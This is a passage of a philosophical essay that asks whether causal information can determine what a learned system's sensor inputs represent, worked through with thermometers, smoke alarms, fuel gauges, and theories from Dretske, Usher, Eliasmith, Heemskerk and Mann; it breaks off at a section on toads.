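# What a learned system's sensor inputs represent, and whether causal information can settle it

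## Sensor inputs, information and content

A sensor input is a value that reaches a system from outside it. Examples are the position of the needle on a fuel gauge, the brightness of a pixel in an image that a classifier receives, and a token (a word or a piece of one) in the text that a language model receives. These values vary because things in the world vary. For example, the needle drops as petrol drains from the tank. A *source* of a sensor input is a variable in the world whose changes cause changes in that input. The input carries information about its sources, in the sense measured by the communication theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

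A needle at the halfway mark also represents the tank as half full. What a state represents is its *content*, which determines what would make the state correct or mistaken. Content is harder to account for physically than information is, and philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of information. In 1981, Fred Dretske based a theory of content on a notion of information. Content matters in practice for trained models. Engineers know exactly which numbers enter a neural network, but this does not tell them what, if anything, those numbers represent in the network. It would be convenient if a causal experiment could determine what they represent.

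### Smoke and smoke alarms

Smoke carries information about fire because fires make smoke, so someone who sees smoke over a hill has good reason to think that something is burning. But smoke cannot be wrong. If a stage crew runs a smoke machine and an onlooker shouts "fire", only the onlooker has made a mistake. By contrast, a smoke alarm that sounds in an empty, cool, clean room is giving a false alarm, even if no one hears it.

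Behavioural ecologists draw a similar distinction between signals and cues, which Mann (2023) applies to philosophy in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*. A honeybee's waggle dance is a *signal* because it evolved because it guides other workers to food. The position of the sun is a *cue*, which philosophers often call a natural sign. Bees steer by it, but no process of selection put the sun there to help them. Both carry information, but Mann attributes content only to signals. Mann names Skyrms and Isaac as opponents of this restriction. They define content from correlations, so they can extend it to cues. Anyone who does this has to explain how a cue such as smoke could misrepresent something.

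### Uncertainty in bits

Take a thermometer with only two marks, "high" and "low", in a town where half of the days are hot and half are mild. Before anyone looks at the thermometer, the heat of the day is as uncertain as a coin toss. Entropy puts a number on that uncertainty. For a source $S$ that takes each value $s$ with probability $p(s)$,

$$H(S) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)}$$

The term $\log_2 1/p(s)$ is the *surprisal* of a value $s$, which is large for rare values and small for common ones. Entropy is the average surprisal. If there are two equally likely values, each has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If nine days in ten were mild, the entropy would fall to about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "mild" would usually be right.

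Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, when one learns the other. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, define it as a difference between two entropies. With $R$ for the reading,

$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$$

where $H(S \mid R)$ is the entropy that remains for someone who has seen the reading. If the thermometer never errs, none remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it shows the wrong mark one day in ten, at random, 0.47 bits remain and the mutual information is 0.53.

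Mutual information measures how much two things vary together, but not why. It is symmetric, so seeing the thermometer removes exactly as much uncertainty about the day's temperature as knowing the day's temperature removes about the thermometer reading, even though the temperature affects the reading and not the other way around.

### Setting the source

A kiosk in the same town sells out of ice cream on every hot day and never on a mild one. Ice cream sales and the thermometer reading then share 1 bit of mutual information, just as the heat of the day and the reading do. But buying ice cream wouldn't change the reading. Sales and the reading share that bit because the heat of the day causes both.

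*Causal informativeness* is the information that a sensor input carries about a source when an intervention varies the source and leaves the other causes as they are. An intervention sets the source from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. The usual notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is $do(s)$ for "someone sets the source to $s$". Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give the formula:

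$$I(S \to R) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_r p(r \mid do(s))\,\log_2 \frac{p(r \mid do(s))}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,p(r \mid do(s'))}$$

The numerator is the probability of a reading $r$ when someone has set the source to $s$. The denominator is the probability of that reading averaged over all the settings. If the settings make no difference to the reading, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so the sum is 0.

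Suppose that someone tosses a coin each morning and, on heads, buys the kiosk's whole stock of ice cream. On tails, the kiosk keeps some back whatever the weather. The thermometer shows "high" on half of the sell-out days and on half of the others, so every fraction in the formula is $\tfrac12$ over $\tfrac12$, and the causal informativeness of the reading about sales is 0 bits. Now suppose that someone instead heats or cools the air around the thermometer. "High" is certain after heating and impossible after cooling, and its average probability is $\tfrac12$. The fraction is therefore 1 over $\tfrac12$, or 2, whose base-2 logarithm is 1, so the reading carries 1 bit about the air. Ay and Polani work through a case with the same structure, in which two variables copy a third. The copies share 1 bit, but the flow from one copy to the other is zero.

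Causal information also differs from mutual information because it is not symmetric between source and reading. Forcing the thermometer to read "high" does not warm the town, so interventions on the reading carry no information about the air temperature. Stotz and Griffiths say this asymmetry distinguishes their interventional measure from ordinary mutual information.

Long records of undisturbed behaviour cannot always replace an intervention. Ay and Polani describe two cells that start in opposite states, 0 and 1, and alternate between them. In one version, each cell copies its neighbour at every step. In the other, each cell flips its own state and ignores its neighbour. Both versions produce the same observed sequence, so transfer entropy, a popular measure calculated from such sequences, is zero in both. Information flow is one bit in the first version and zero in the second. So when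 nobody can set a source at will, any estimate of its causal informativeness depends on a causal model that must be justified by argument.

The clause about leaving other causes as they are also affects the amount of causal informativeness. For example, a headset can remove street noise by subtracting one microphone's signal from another's. The noise reaches the output by two routes that cancel, so varying it leaves the output unchanged and the causal informativeness is zero. If one microphone is taped over, the noise comes through. Ay and Polani give an abstract version of this, in which a source has no visible effect on a downstream variable until an intermediate variable is held fixed, and then the flow rises from 0 to 1 bit. The amount depends on what is held fixed, and the definition above fixes only the source.

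"Causal informativeness" is not a settled term. Ay and Polani call their quantity information flow. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, reached much the same idea from the philosophy of biology and called it causal specificity. Simoes (2024) describes "causal information gain", which descends from their work and arose in interpretable machine learning. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), however, lists information flow among the measures that violate its postulates for causal strength, and finds the failures in diagrams of three variables or fewer. Its alternative is to treat each arrow in a causal diagram as a channel, corrupt the channel, and compare the probabilities before and after. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, proposes another version of mutual information for causal use. Small differences in bits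 between two candidate sources therefore deserve little weight.

### Which distribution?

The formula needs weights $p(s)$ but does not specify where they come from. As Griffiths and colleagues write, the specificity of a cause is therefore "not well defined without a probability distribution" over its states.

Ay and Polani take the weights from the system's own behaviour, which amounts to setting the source to each value as often as it would occur without intervention. Under this natural distribution, the two-mark thermometer carries 0.08 bits about the air when it is moved to a cold town where one day in a hundred is hot. Under a uniform distribution, with heat and mildness equally frequent, it carries 1 bit, as it did before the move. The natural figure measures how much a reading reveals in a particular place. The uniform figure comes closer to a property of the instrument, since the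 thermometer itself is the same in both towns.

It only comes closer, because "uniform" depends on how one divides up the source. Suppose temperatures run from 10 to 40 degrees and the mark changes at 30. Weighting "hot" and "mild" equally gives 1 bit. Weighting every degree equally makes hot air half as frequent as mild air and gives 0.92 bits.

The same difficulty arises in biology. The fruit fly gene DSCAM can yield 38,016 different proteins, depending on how the cell splices the gene's transcript. Weber reports in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that Griffiths and colleagues compared two causes of a protein's sequence in the neurons of a fly's brain. Splicing scored 15.2 bits and DNA scored 0, because DNA does not vary among those neurons. In a population where the DNA does vary, it would score above zero even if the chemistry were the same. Griffiths and colleagues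 offer the 15.2 bits as a measure of actual variation, but Weber points out that the figure assumes all 38,016 variants are equally common. No one had the real frequencies, and if a few variants dominate, the true figure is lower.

Weber also rejects the other extreme, counting every physically possible state of a cause, because that would include bizarre states such as cells whose genetic code changes after every step of protein synthesis. He proposes counting only the values that natural processes could produce with some real probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. For a thermometer, that would exclude temperatures at which the glass melts. The restriction seems sensible, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that information alone will account for content, since "working normally" already assumes a standard of how things ought to go.

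For any choice of weights that gives each setting some weight, the causal informativeness is zero if the settings make no difference to the reading, and above zero otherwise.

### Evidence of content, or content itself

Two claims about causal informativeness are easy to confuse. On the *evidence claim*, if an input carries a lot of causal information about a source, that is a reason to think it represents the source, though something else may make it so. Wet pavement is likewise evidence of rain but isn't what rain is. On the *grounding claim*, representing the source consists in carrying that information. Counterexamples are a much more serious problem for the grounding claim because, unlike the evidence claim, it cannot tolerate exceptions.

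A first difficulty is that the number of bits a sensor carries does not determine what its readings represent. Suppose the factory printed the thermometer's two marks the wrong way round, so that it shows "low" on every hot day. It still carries 1 bit about the air, but every reading is wrong. A defender of the grounding claim can reply that what a reading represents depends on the whole table of probabilities $p(r \mid do(s))$ rather than the number of bits. On this view, "low" represents heat because the table pairs it with heat, so no reading is wrong.

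The reply is hard to accept for a household thermometer, because the maker's printed scale seems to determine what a reading means, but it is much more plausible for a learned system. A network trained on the misprinted thermometer's readings has no access to the printed scale. It receives one of two values, learns that the first goes with heat, and performs well. If its inputs have content at all, the pattern of what caused them during training is a better guide to that content than the instrument's label.

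Breakdowns are harder to reconcile with the grounding claim. If the thermometer jams at "high" after the network has finished training, the network's input no longer carries any causal information about the temperature. Yet on a mild day we would naturally say that the input is mistaken, and it can be mistaken only if it still has content. A defender of the grounding claim therefore has to appeal to the information the input used to carry, and explain why the content depends on that period rather than the present.

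Causal information also depends on how often each source occurs. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm sounds whenever there is a fire or someone burns toast, and that toast burns on one day in ten and the kitchen catches fire on one day in a thousand, independently. At these frequencies the alarm carries about 0.46 bits about toast and 0.003 bits about fire, so it is some 140 times as informative about toast, even though people install smoke alarms because of fires. Giving the source being measured a uniform distribution narrows the gap to 0.99 bits for toast and 0.76 for fire, but toast stays ahead. If the grounding claim means that the alarm represents the source it carries the most bits about, it represents burnt toast. If the claim means that the alarm represents every source it carries any bits about, it represents "fire or toast", and burnt toast can never cause a false alarm. This is an instance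 of the disjunction problem in philosophy. An investigator who treats the bits only as evidence has less difficulty, because she can weigh them alongside what she knows about the alarm's purpose.

### Mann's challenge

Many philosophers doubt that Shannon's mathematics bears on content at all. Dretske and Daniel Dennett both held that communication theory measures how much information a signal carries but not what that information is. This view draws support from Shannon's statement that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

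Mann argues that philosophers have misread Shannon's remark that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem. Shannon was writing about the message before it is encoded. An engineer who has to send a string of letters down a wire need not care whether the letters form English words. But on Mann's account, the signal in the wire represents the message. Suppose a sender codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, tosses heads, tails, heads, and transmits 101. The receiver has to reconstruct the sequence of tosses, and Mann argues that its success can be explained only if 101 stands for heads, tails, heads. Textbooks use such language throughout. For example, the source coding theorem gives the smallest average number of binary symbols that can *describe* what a source produces, and it is hard to state the theorem without a verb like that.

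Mann accepts one of the sceptics' premises, that mutual information cannot distinguish signals from cues. Cosmologists use it to relate the shapes of galaxies to their surroundings, though no one thinks galaxies are sending signals. But communication theory contains more than mutual information. The noisy-channel theorem concerns how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a message when noise corrupts the signal, and it assumes a sender who can choose the code. Kelly's theorem, by contrast, limits how much a receiver can gain by acting on a variable that correlates with something important, and it holds even when that variable is only a cue. Mann credits Martínez with a similar complaint, that philosophers treat the theory as if it offered only measures of correlation.

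A sceptic can object that turning H into 1 only swaps one symbol for another, which gives nothing a meaning. Mann accepts this, but holds that 101 has content because design or natural selection has given sender and receiver a joint task, which they use the code to carry out. This is a form of *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that derive content from function. In the version Mann takes from Ruth Millikan, a signal's content is the state of the world required for the receiver's response to succeed.

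The argument defends communication theory well but gives little support to the grounding claim, because on Mann's account the code fixes the content and gets its authority from the joint design, while the bits measure how well the arrangement performs. It is also unclear how far the model extends beyond telegraphs. A thermometer's maker chose its scale, but a camera's designers may never have heard of the network that later trains on its photographs, and the sunlight that made the pictures had no sender. To apply communication theory to inputs like these, one must first decide what counts as the sender and what the joint task is, since the theory takes both as given.

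### The inputs that interpretability takes for granted

Interpretability research tries to work out what computations go on inside trained models. Researchers often change an internal state, observe the effect on the output, and infer what the state represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives this practice a philosophical basis. Its main example is a task that psychologists set for children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of items, say two shapes and two faces, and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both.

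A small circuit solves the task. Two of its four inputs stand for the shapes and two for the faces. One intermediate variable, $B_1$, registers whether the shapes match, another, $B_2$, registers whether the faces have the same expression, and the output registers whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. On this account, a neural network implements the circuit if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the circuit, under some suitable translation between the two. Geiger and others had earlier found such a match in a trained network, once they rotated the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity.

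$B_2$ then gets its content from its place in the circuit. It carries information about whether the expressions match, and the circuit uses that information to produce the answer. It can also misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter forces $B_2$ to "different", its value is wrong and makes the output wrong.

All this depends on Geiger and colleagues' explicit assumption that the inputs and outputs are "already associated with semantic content." They set aside how the inputs and outputs acquired that content. For the circuit, they stipulate what the inputs represent. For a child, they suppose that perception has already registered a diamond or a smiling face before the comparison starts. Neither approach works for the raw input of a trained network, because that input is a grid of pixel values in which no earlier process has registered a face.

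The causal role of a system's internal states does not settle what they represent either. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that under minimal conditions every network implements every algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They conclude that representations "understood purely through their causal role" will not be enough to explain how a system generalises. Error raises a related problem. Suppose that a network fits the circuit except on one pair of faces. A slightly different circuit, with that exception built in, fits it perfectly. Calling the exception a mistake requires some further reason to prefer the simpler circuit, such as a tendency in the larger system to correct the response.

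What a network's later states represent depends on what its inputs represent. If the faces were replaced with arrows, the same wiring would make $B_2$ register whether the arrows point in the same direction. Even with faces, the inputs could represent several things, because an input that varies with a person's expression also varies with the light on the lens and the numbers in the image file. For example, the network's counterpart of $B_2$ might come out as "different" for photographs of two identical smiles, one taken in sun and one in shade. This output is an error if the inputs represent expressions but correct if they represent patterns of light, and no intervention on the network's inner layers can settle which they represent.

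## A fuel gauge: one source, and how far back content reaches

A fuel gauge is about the most favourable case for the grounding claim, because one source, the petrol in the tank, accounts for nearly all of the needle's movement. In a common design, a float rests on the petrol at the end of a hinged arm. As the tank drains, the float sinks and the arm slides a contact along a resistor. This changes the voltage on a wire to the dashboard, and the voltage sets the angle of the needle.

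Every link in this chain affects the needle's position, so a mechanic can raise the needle without adding petrol by lifting the float or connecting a battery to the wire. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, uses the gauge to introduce the distance problem. The needle seems to represent the petrol level, but its position also carries information about the current in the wire. Either fire or toast can set off a smoke alarm, but in a working gauge fuel and current are both involved in every reading, so asking which one caused it doesn't help us decide what the needle represents.

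### The right cause, under normal conditions

The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave causal theories of content much of their modern form in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells his example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it, even though it looks equally like Trudy. A bad photograph of Judy might look like neither twin. Similarly, if two identical cars each have half a tank of petrol, each fuel gauge matches the level in both tanks, but it represents only the petrol in its own car because only that petrol moves its needle.

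A thump on the dashboard can move the needle, so causing a reading isn't enough to make something what the reading represents. To handle this, Stampe appealed to what he called fidelity conditions. A tree usually adds one ring a year but may add none in a terrible season, so twelve rings mean twelve years if conditions were normal. On this approach, the half mark represents the level that would put the needle there if the gauge were working normally. A reading can therefore be wrong. If corrosion holds the needle at half while the tank runs dry, the reading still means "half full".

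Jerry Fodor asked why normal conditions should determine what a state means when conditions are abnormal. If the contact were corroded in this way, an empty tank would leave the needle at half, so why doesn't the half mark on a corroded gauge mean "empty"? The natural reply is that the gauge is supposed to read half when the tank is half full. That reply appeals to the gauge's function, as Stampe did.

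Appealing to normal conditions doesn't settle how far back along the causal chain content reaches. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a dog affects the brain through an image on the retina however good the light is, so the image is a cause under normal conditions too. Likewise, in a gauge that works perfectly, the voltage moves the needle as reliably as the fuel does.

### Dretske's certainty

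Dretske's theory of 1981 put probability in place of causation. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give his definition. Under given background conditions, a state $R$ carries the information that $S$ is the case if and only if

$$P(S \mid R) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(S) < 1$$

In other words, the state makes $S$ certain, and $S$ was not certain already.

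Few signals guarantee anything specific by themselves. Ryder imagines a thermometer that may have a small hole in its glass that leaks alcohol. The height of the column then guarantees only a long disjunction: either it is 10 degrees and there is no hole, or it is 10.5 degrees and there is a hole of a certain size, and so on. Dretske therefore held fixed the *channel conditions*, facts about the route from source to signal, such as whether the glass is intact. For the fuel gauge, they would include a charged battery and a float that doesn't leak.

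These conditions are hard to choose without already knowing the content. As Ryder points out, good light is a sensible channel condition for recognising tubas but a poor one for recognising stars. With the gauge, the definition allows different choices. Someone who thinks the needle represents fuel will hold the float and the resistor fixed, while someone who thinks it represents voltage need only hold the dashboard end fixed, and will say that a leaking float causes no error.

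Dretske also required content to be among the most specific information that a state carries. A reading of "half full" guarantees that the tank is between a quarter and three quarters full, but this vaguer fact isn't its content. However, an exact voltage is as specific as an exact fuel level, and if every part works perfectly, the needle's position guarantees both. The definition then doesn't determine which one the needle represents.

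A more notorious problem was explaining error. If the half mark carries the information that the tank is half full only when the tank is half full, it can never carry that information falsely. Dretske tried to limit this guarantee to a learning period, after which the state could be wrong. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that this failed, partly because the same difficulties recur within the learning period. They add that in nature one state hardly ever makes another certain, even with background conditions held fixed.

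### Choosing the best match

Later theories drop the guarantee and look for the strongest statistical link. Artiga and Sebastián set out a version that Marius Usher proposed in 2001, building on Shannon's mutual information. A state $R_i$ represents $S_i$ if and only if, for every alternative $j$,

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

The left inequality requires that nothing else sets off the state as reliably as $S_i$ does. The right one requires that no other state of the system is as good a sign of $S_i$. Suppose one group of neurons responds mainly to dogs and another to mammals in general. Even if dogs excite the mammal group more than any other animal does, activity in the dog group makes a dog more probable than activity in the mammal group does, so only the dog group represents dogs. The dog group can also misrepresent, since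 a fat cat will sometimes set it off.

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, looks instead for "the causally related set that has the highest statistical dependence" with a neuron's responses under all stimulus conditions. Requiring the set to be "causally related" excludes correlations that come from a shared cause, such as the match between the brain states of two people looking at the same cat. Considering all stimulus conditions allows for a particular response to be mistaken. Across all stimuli, the responses of the blowfly's H1 neuron depend most strongly on horizontal velocity. If an experimenter flashes several stationary lights in quick succession, H1 responds as if something had moved. Eliasmith says that this response refers to the flashes, because it depends most strongly on them on that occasion, but still means velocity, so it misrepresents the flashes.

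The most recent version is the theory that Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, calls maxMI. A representation's content is whichever item, among a set of candidates, shares the most mutual information with it. In a toy example, a neuron helps someone to recognise faces, and the candidates are the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. With invented scores of 1.147, 0.230 and 0.451, the neuron represents the distance between the eyes. (The top score is impossible in bits, since the neuron is active one time in ten and so has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, but the example needs only the ranking.)

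Heemskerk adds three constraints. Values of the neuron's activity count only if later parts of the system can use them, and values of an outside item count only if the senses can tell them apart. Each candidate item must also be one that could help explain what the neuron's subsystem contributes to some larger capacity, such as recognising faces. He presents maxMI as a theory that parts of neuroscience already assume. For example, experimenters show a neuron many images and average the ones that made it fire. If the stimuli have a suitable statistical distribution, this method picks out the feature that shares the most information with the firing.

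### Why the nearest cause wins

To apply these theories to the gauge, let the fuel $F$ be either "full" or "empty" with equal probability. Let the voltage $V$ fail to match the fuel 10% of the time and the needle $N$ fail to match the voltage 5% of the time, independently. The needle disagrees with the fuel when exactly one of the two steps goes wrong, and the probability of that is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

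Write $h(x)$ for the entropy of a two-valued variable that takes one of its values with probability $x$. Then

$$I(F;N) = 1 - h(0.14) = 0.42 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(V;N) = 1 - h(0.05) = 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

These figures also measure causal informativeness, because nothing outside the chain affects two of its links at once. Filling and draining the tank at random would give 0.42, and switching the voltage at random would give 0.71. So if a reading represents its most informative cause, the needle represents the voltage. Usher's comparison of causes gives the same result, since "full" on the dial has a probability of 0.95 given the matching voltage and 0.86 given a full tank.

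Different error rates would not rescue the fuel. The information that the needle carries about fuel and voltage together can be divided up in two ways:

$$I(N;F,V) = I(N;V) + I(N;F \mid V) = I(N;F) + I(N;V \mid F)$$

Here $I(N;F \mid V)$ is the information that the needle and the fuel share for someone who already knows the voltage. It is zero, because the fuel affects the needle only by way of the voltage. Statisticians say that the voltage *screens off* the fuel. That leaves

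$$I(N;V) = I(N;F) + I(N;V \mid F)$$

and since mutual information is never negative, the needle carries at least as much information about the voltage as about the fuel. Information theorists call this result the *data processing inequality*. In the example the gap is about 0.3 bits, which come from the occasions when the voltage fails to match the fuel and the needle follows the voltage. If the voltage always matched the fuel, the gap would close and the two would tie. The fuel can never come out ahead.

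On Dretske's definition, the reading of a perfect gauge carries information about fuel and voltage equally. On the newer theories, which don't require certainty, a little noise between the tank and the wire makes the voltage a better candidate than the fuel for what the reading represents. This is awkward because dropping the certainty requirement was supposed to improve the theory of content.

Artiga and Sebastián raise the same objection with an example from the brain. Neuroscientists usually take a region called the fusiform face area to represent faces. But if cells in that region depend strongly on faces, they will normally depend even more strongly on the earlier neural activity through which faces affect them. The theory then implies that the face area represents activity in another part of the brain. Eliasmith anticipated this problem and concedes that his hypothesis, left as it stands,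 leads to "a kind of solipsism".

The inequality assumes that each voltage has the probability that the fuel gives it. If we instead give every candidate cause its own uniform distribution, the needle can carry more information about the fuel than about the voltage. Suppose the wire in a noiseless gauge could also carry a third voltage, a surge that never occurs in use and would drop the needle to "empty". The needle then carries 1 bit about the fuel but only 0.92 bits about the voltage, because two of the three equally weighted voltages produce the same reading. This is a weak reason to favor the fuel, since the result depends on counting the surge.

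### Leaving the wire off the list

We could also keep fuel as the content by excluding voltage from the candidates, but restricting them to natural kinds, as Robert Rupert does, doesn't exclude it. Natural kinds are the sorts of thing that are useful to classify in successful sciences, and voltage is as respectable a scientific quantity as any.

Eliasmith rules out, as what a representation represents, anything linked to it by the system's own computation. When someone reaches for a pen, an emulator in the brain computes the feedback to expect from the arm before it arrives. The emulator's state depends most strongly on the actual feedback signal, but that dependence is part of the brain's computation, so the signal is ruled out. The best remaining candidate for what the emulator represents is the arm's position, which seems right.

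Artiga and Sebastián object that many philosophers define computation as an operation on representations. Under that definition, nobody can apply the rule without first knowing what represents what. They also argue that the rule excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other brain states, and too little, because it leaves in nearer causes outside the head, such as the light that reaches the eye from a face.

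The gauge has the same problem. If its computation starts at the wire, the height of the float is still a candidate for what the gauge represents, and it is nearer to the needle than the petrol is. If the computation starts at the float, the nearest outside cause is the height of the petrol at that spot, which on a steep hill doesn't reliably show how much is in the tank. What the gauge represents therefore depends largely on where we say it begins. For the raw input of a trained model, the boundary is the input itself, so the rule excludes none of the input's causes, and the nearest cause of a pixel value is an electrical charge in the camera.

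Heemskerk narrows the candidates according to what needs explaining. An explanation of how people recognise faces has to mention faces, which are distal. He argues that if the explanation is accurate, the system really uses information about the face, not about the nearer links in the causal chain. Similarly, an explanation of how drivers avoid running out of petrol has to mention petrol.

But the needle's position is a single physical state that carries information about both the petrol and the voltage, so we need evidence that a driver who acts on it uses one kind of information and not the other. Heemskerk's own treatment of ants suggests a test. An ant steers by the sun, but it would behave the same way near a giant ultraviolet bulb, so he thinks it probably represents something much more proximal than the sun. A driver would also behave the same way if a mechanic clipped a battery to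 the wire, so by this test the needle represents the voltage rather than the petrol.

Heemskerk could accept this. Nicholas Shea, whose theory relies on a weaker notion of correlation, worries that mutual information favours proximal properties. Heemskerk replies that Shea wants to explain why an organism has a representation at all, which may well involve distal things like predators, whereas maxMI concerns how the organism carries out a task. Proximal content may be adequate for explaining that. For example, a technician tracing a fault on the dashboard will get further by thinking about volts than about petrol. But then maxMI doesn't support the ordinary belief that the gauge represents fuel.

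### Asking what the gauge is for

The obvious reason to say that the needle represents fuel is that carmakers fit gauges to show drivers how much fuel they have. Artiga and Sebastián think appealing to function is the most promising way to deal with distance, because a state may have the function of representing something distal even though it correlates better with something nearer. They conclude that if states correlate best with their proximal causes but usually have distal contents, it is unclear what correlation contributes to an informational theory.

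A gauge gets its function from people who can already think about petrol. Ryder notes that explaining the mind this way would lead to a regress, since the contents of those people's thoughts would need explaining too. So an account of perception needs functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. The question of how far back content reaches also arises again for functions. The firm that supplies the dashboard unit may test it with a power supply and no petrol. The unit passes if the needle follows the voltage, which is what the firm made it to do.

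### Three detectors and a vote

The data processing inequality applies when all of a source's influence passes through one intermediate cause. Suppose that a tank has three separate detectors, each of which reports "full" or "empty" and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A circuit takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two detectors are wrong, which has a probability of

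$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

so the vote carries 0.82 bits about the tank. It disagrees with any given detector 9% of the time, and so shares only 0.56 bits with it. The distal source now beats each of the proximal ones. This is possible because no single detector screens off the tank. Someone who knows what one detector reports can still learn something about the vote by looking in the tank.

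Intervention widens the gap. If an engineer disconnects one detector from the tank and sets it by tossing a coin, the other two determine the vote whenever they agree, which is 82% of the time. So the vote's causal informativeness about that detector is only 0.02 bits. The 0.56 bits come mostly from the tank driving all three detectors.

A defender of proximal content can reply by treating the three detectors as one cause. Their joint state determines the vote, so the vote carries one bit of information about that state, compared with 0.82 bits about the tank. The three detectors together also screen off the tank from the vote, so the inequality applies again. Anyone who wants to keep the tank as the content needs a reason to reject the three detectors together as a candidate.

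Fodor offered a reason of this kind for beliefs. A person can come to believe that a tuba is nearby by seeing it, hearing it, or being told so in any language she understands. Endlessly many patterns of sensory stimulation could produce the belief, and Fodor held that tubas can figure in a law of nature but such an open-ended list can't. Ryder finds this reasonable for beliefs but points out that it fails for hardwired perception, where the possible patterns are limited. It also fails for the vote, because three two-valued detectors have only eight joint states, four of which produce the verdict "full".

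A trained image classifier falls somewhere between the two. Nobody could write out all the pixel patterns that would activate one of its internal units, so the unit looks like one of Fodor's beliefs. Yet the number of possible images is finite, and the network's weights determine which of them activate the unit. It is hard to say whether the collection of patterns is therefore too unruly to be a content, and Fodor's remark about laws doesn't settle it.

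Heemskerk has a related answer to the data processing inequality. The inequality holds for a Markov chain, in which each stage depends only on the one before it, and perception is almost certainly not like that. The brain feeds stored information back into earlier stages, so a later stage can carry more information about a distal source than the stage before it. A driver who remembers filling up this morning can know more about the tank than she could learn from the voltage on the wire. But her memory is a second route by which information from the tank reaches her. Together, the needle and the memory screen off the tank from her judgement, just as the three detectors do in the vote example.

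This reply works better for internal states than for single inputs. The vote can combine several inputs, so errors that affect only one of them tend to average out. A needle depends on only one wire, and a pixel value depends on the charge in one small part of a camera's sensor. Any influence of the scene on the pixel has to pass through that charge. So the rule of the most informative cause might assign something inside the camera to each of a network's inputs and, if we compare causes one at a time, a distant object to its internal state. The internal state would then represent an object that none of its inputs represents.

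### Springs, lamps and flies

Besides the distance problem, Artiga and Sebastián raise three other objections, one of which concerns the number of representations and contents. Many cars have a warning lamp as well as a needle. If the lamp is the better sign of an empty tank, then by Usher's comparison of states the needle at "empty" doesn't represent an empty tank. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of visual and auditory brain networks that both track an object as it passes behind a screen. Some psychologists think this duplication improves perception. They may be mistaken, but a definition of representation shouldn't rule out their hypothesis in advance. MaxMI avoids the objection because it ranks the possible contents of one state and doesn't compare states with each other.

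The converse case is a single state with two contents, such as a colour signal that two different mixtures of light produce. Choosing only the best match excludes the second-best, however close it is. Rupert suggested that if two kinds of thing set off a state about equally often, and far more often than anything else does, the state represents either of them. Heemskerk similarly accepts exact ties. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this can't distinguish an ambiguous state from one that regularly misrepresents in the same way.

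Disjunctions cause further trouble for maxMI. Heemskerk leaves open whether a set of items will always share more information with a state than any one of them does. If the set counts as a single joint variable, it won't always share more, but it can never share less. In the gauge calculations, adding the fuel to the voltage left the total at 0.71 bits, while adding detectors to a detector raised it from 0.56 to 1. Without a limit on combining candidates, the largest set will therefore always have the highest total or tie for it.

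Another question is why a state represents anything at all. A full tank weighs more than an empty one, so the car's rear springs carry information about the fuel, but nobody thinks they represent it. Artiga and Sebastián argue that information is too common to separate representations from everything else, since every effect carries some information about its causes. Heemskerk's account can separate them because it requires a representation to stand between an input and an output and to have values that later parts of the system can use. The needle meets this requirement when there is a driver to read it, and the springs don't. But the requirement adds use to information, and Artiga and Sebastián already allow that a theory could solve the problem by adding something to information.

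Their remaining objection is that a representation can be wrong most of the time. The dronefly is harmless but resembles a honeybee, so predators that have learned to avoid bees avoid it too. Suppose a predator's "bee" state responds to 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies, and droneflies make up 60% of these insects. Droneflies then set off the state more often than bees do. Artiga and Sebastián say the state still represents bees and is usually wrong. On Usher's theory it can't represent bees, because they don't set it off more reliably than droneflies do. If bees evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, droneflies would become the best match.

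They also object that content shouldn't depend on how common things are, because then killing some bees could change what a predator's state means. Usher's comparison of causes avoids this objection, because the chance that a bee sets off the state is the same however many bees there are. The objection applies better to maxMI, whose bits depend on frequency, as the smoke alarm's did.

If we accept the result that the predator represents droneflies, it is hard to explain why it refuses to eat them. We could say instead that it represents "bee-looking things", which makes the content the insect's appearance, a more proximal cause than the insect itself. This is believable for a simple predator but less so for a person, who can think about bees as such even if most of the insects she calls bees are droneflies. The predator avoids these insects because bees sting, but the probabilities that link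 its brain state to bees and droneflies don't include that fact about the consequences of its behaviour.

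## A toad's prey detector: error and function

Like the predator that avoids bee-like insects, a toad benefits from responding to worm-like things because many of them are worms. Philosophers who think such benefits help determine content often argue about frogs and toads, because physiologists know in unusual detail what makes these animals hunt.

### What sets off the hunt

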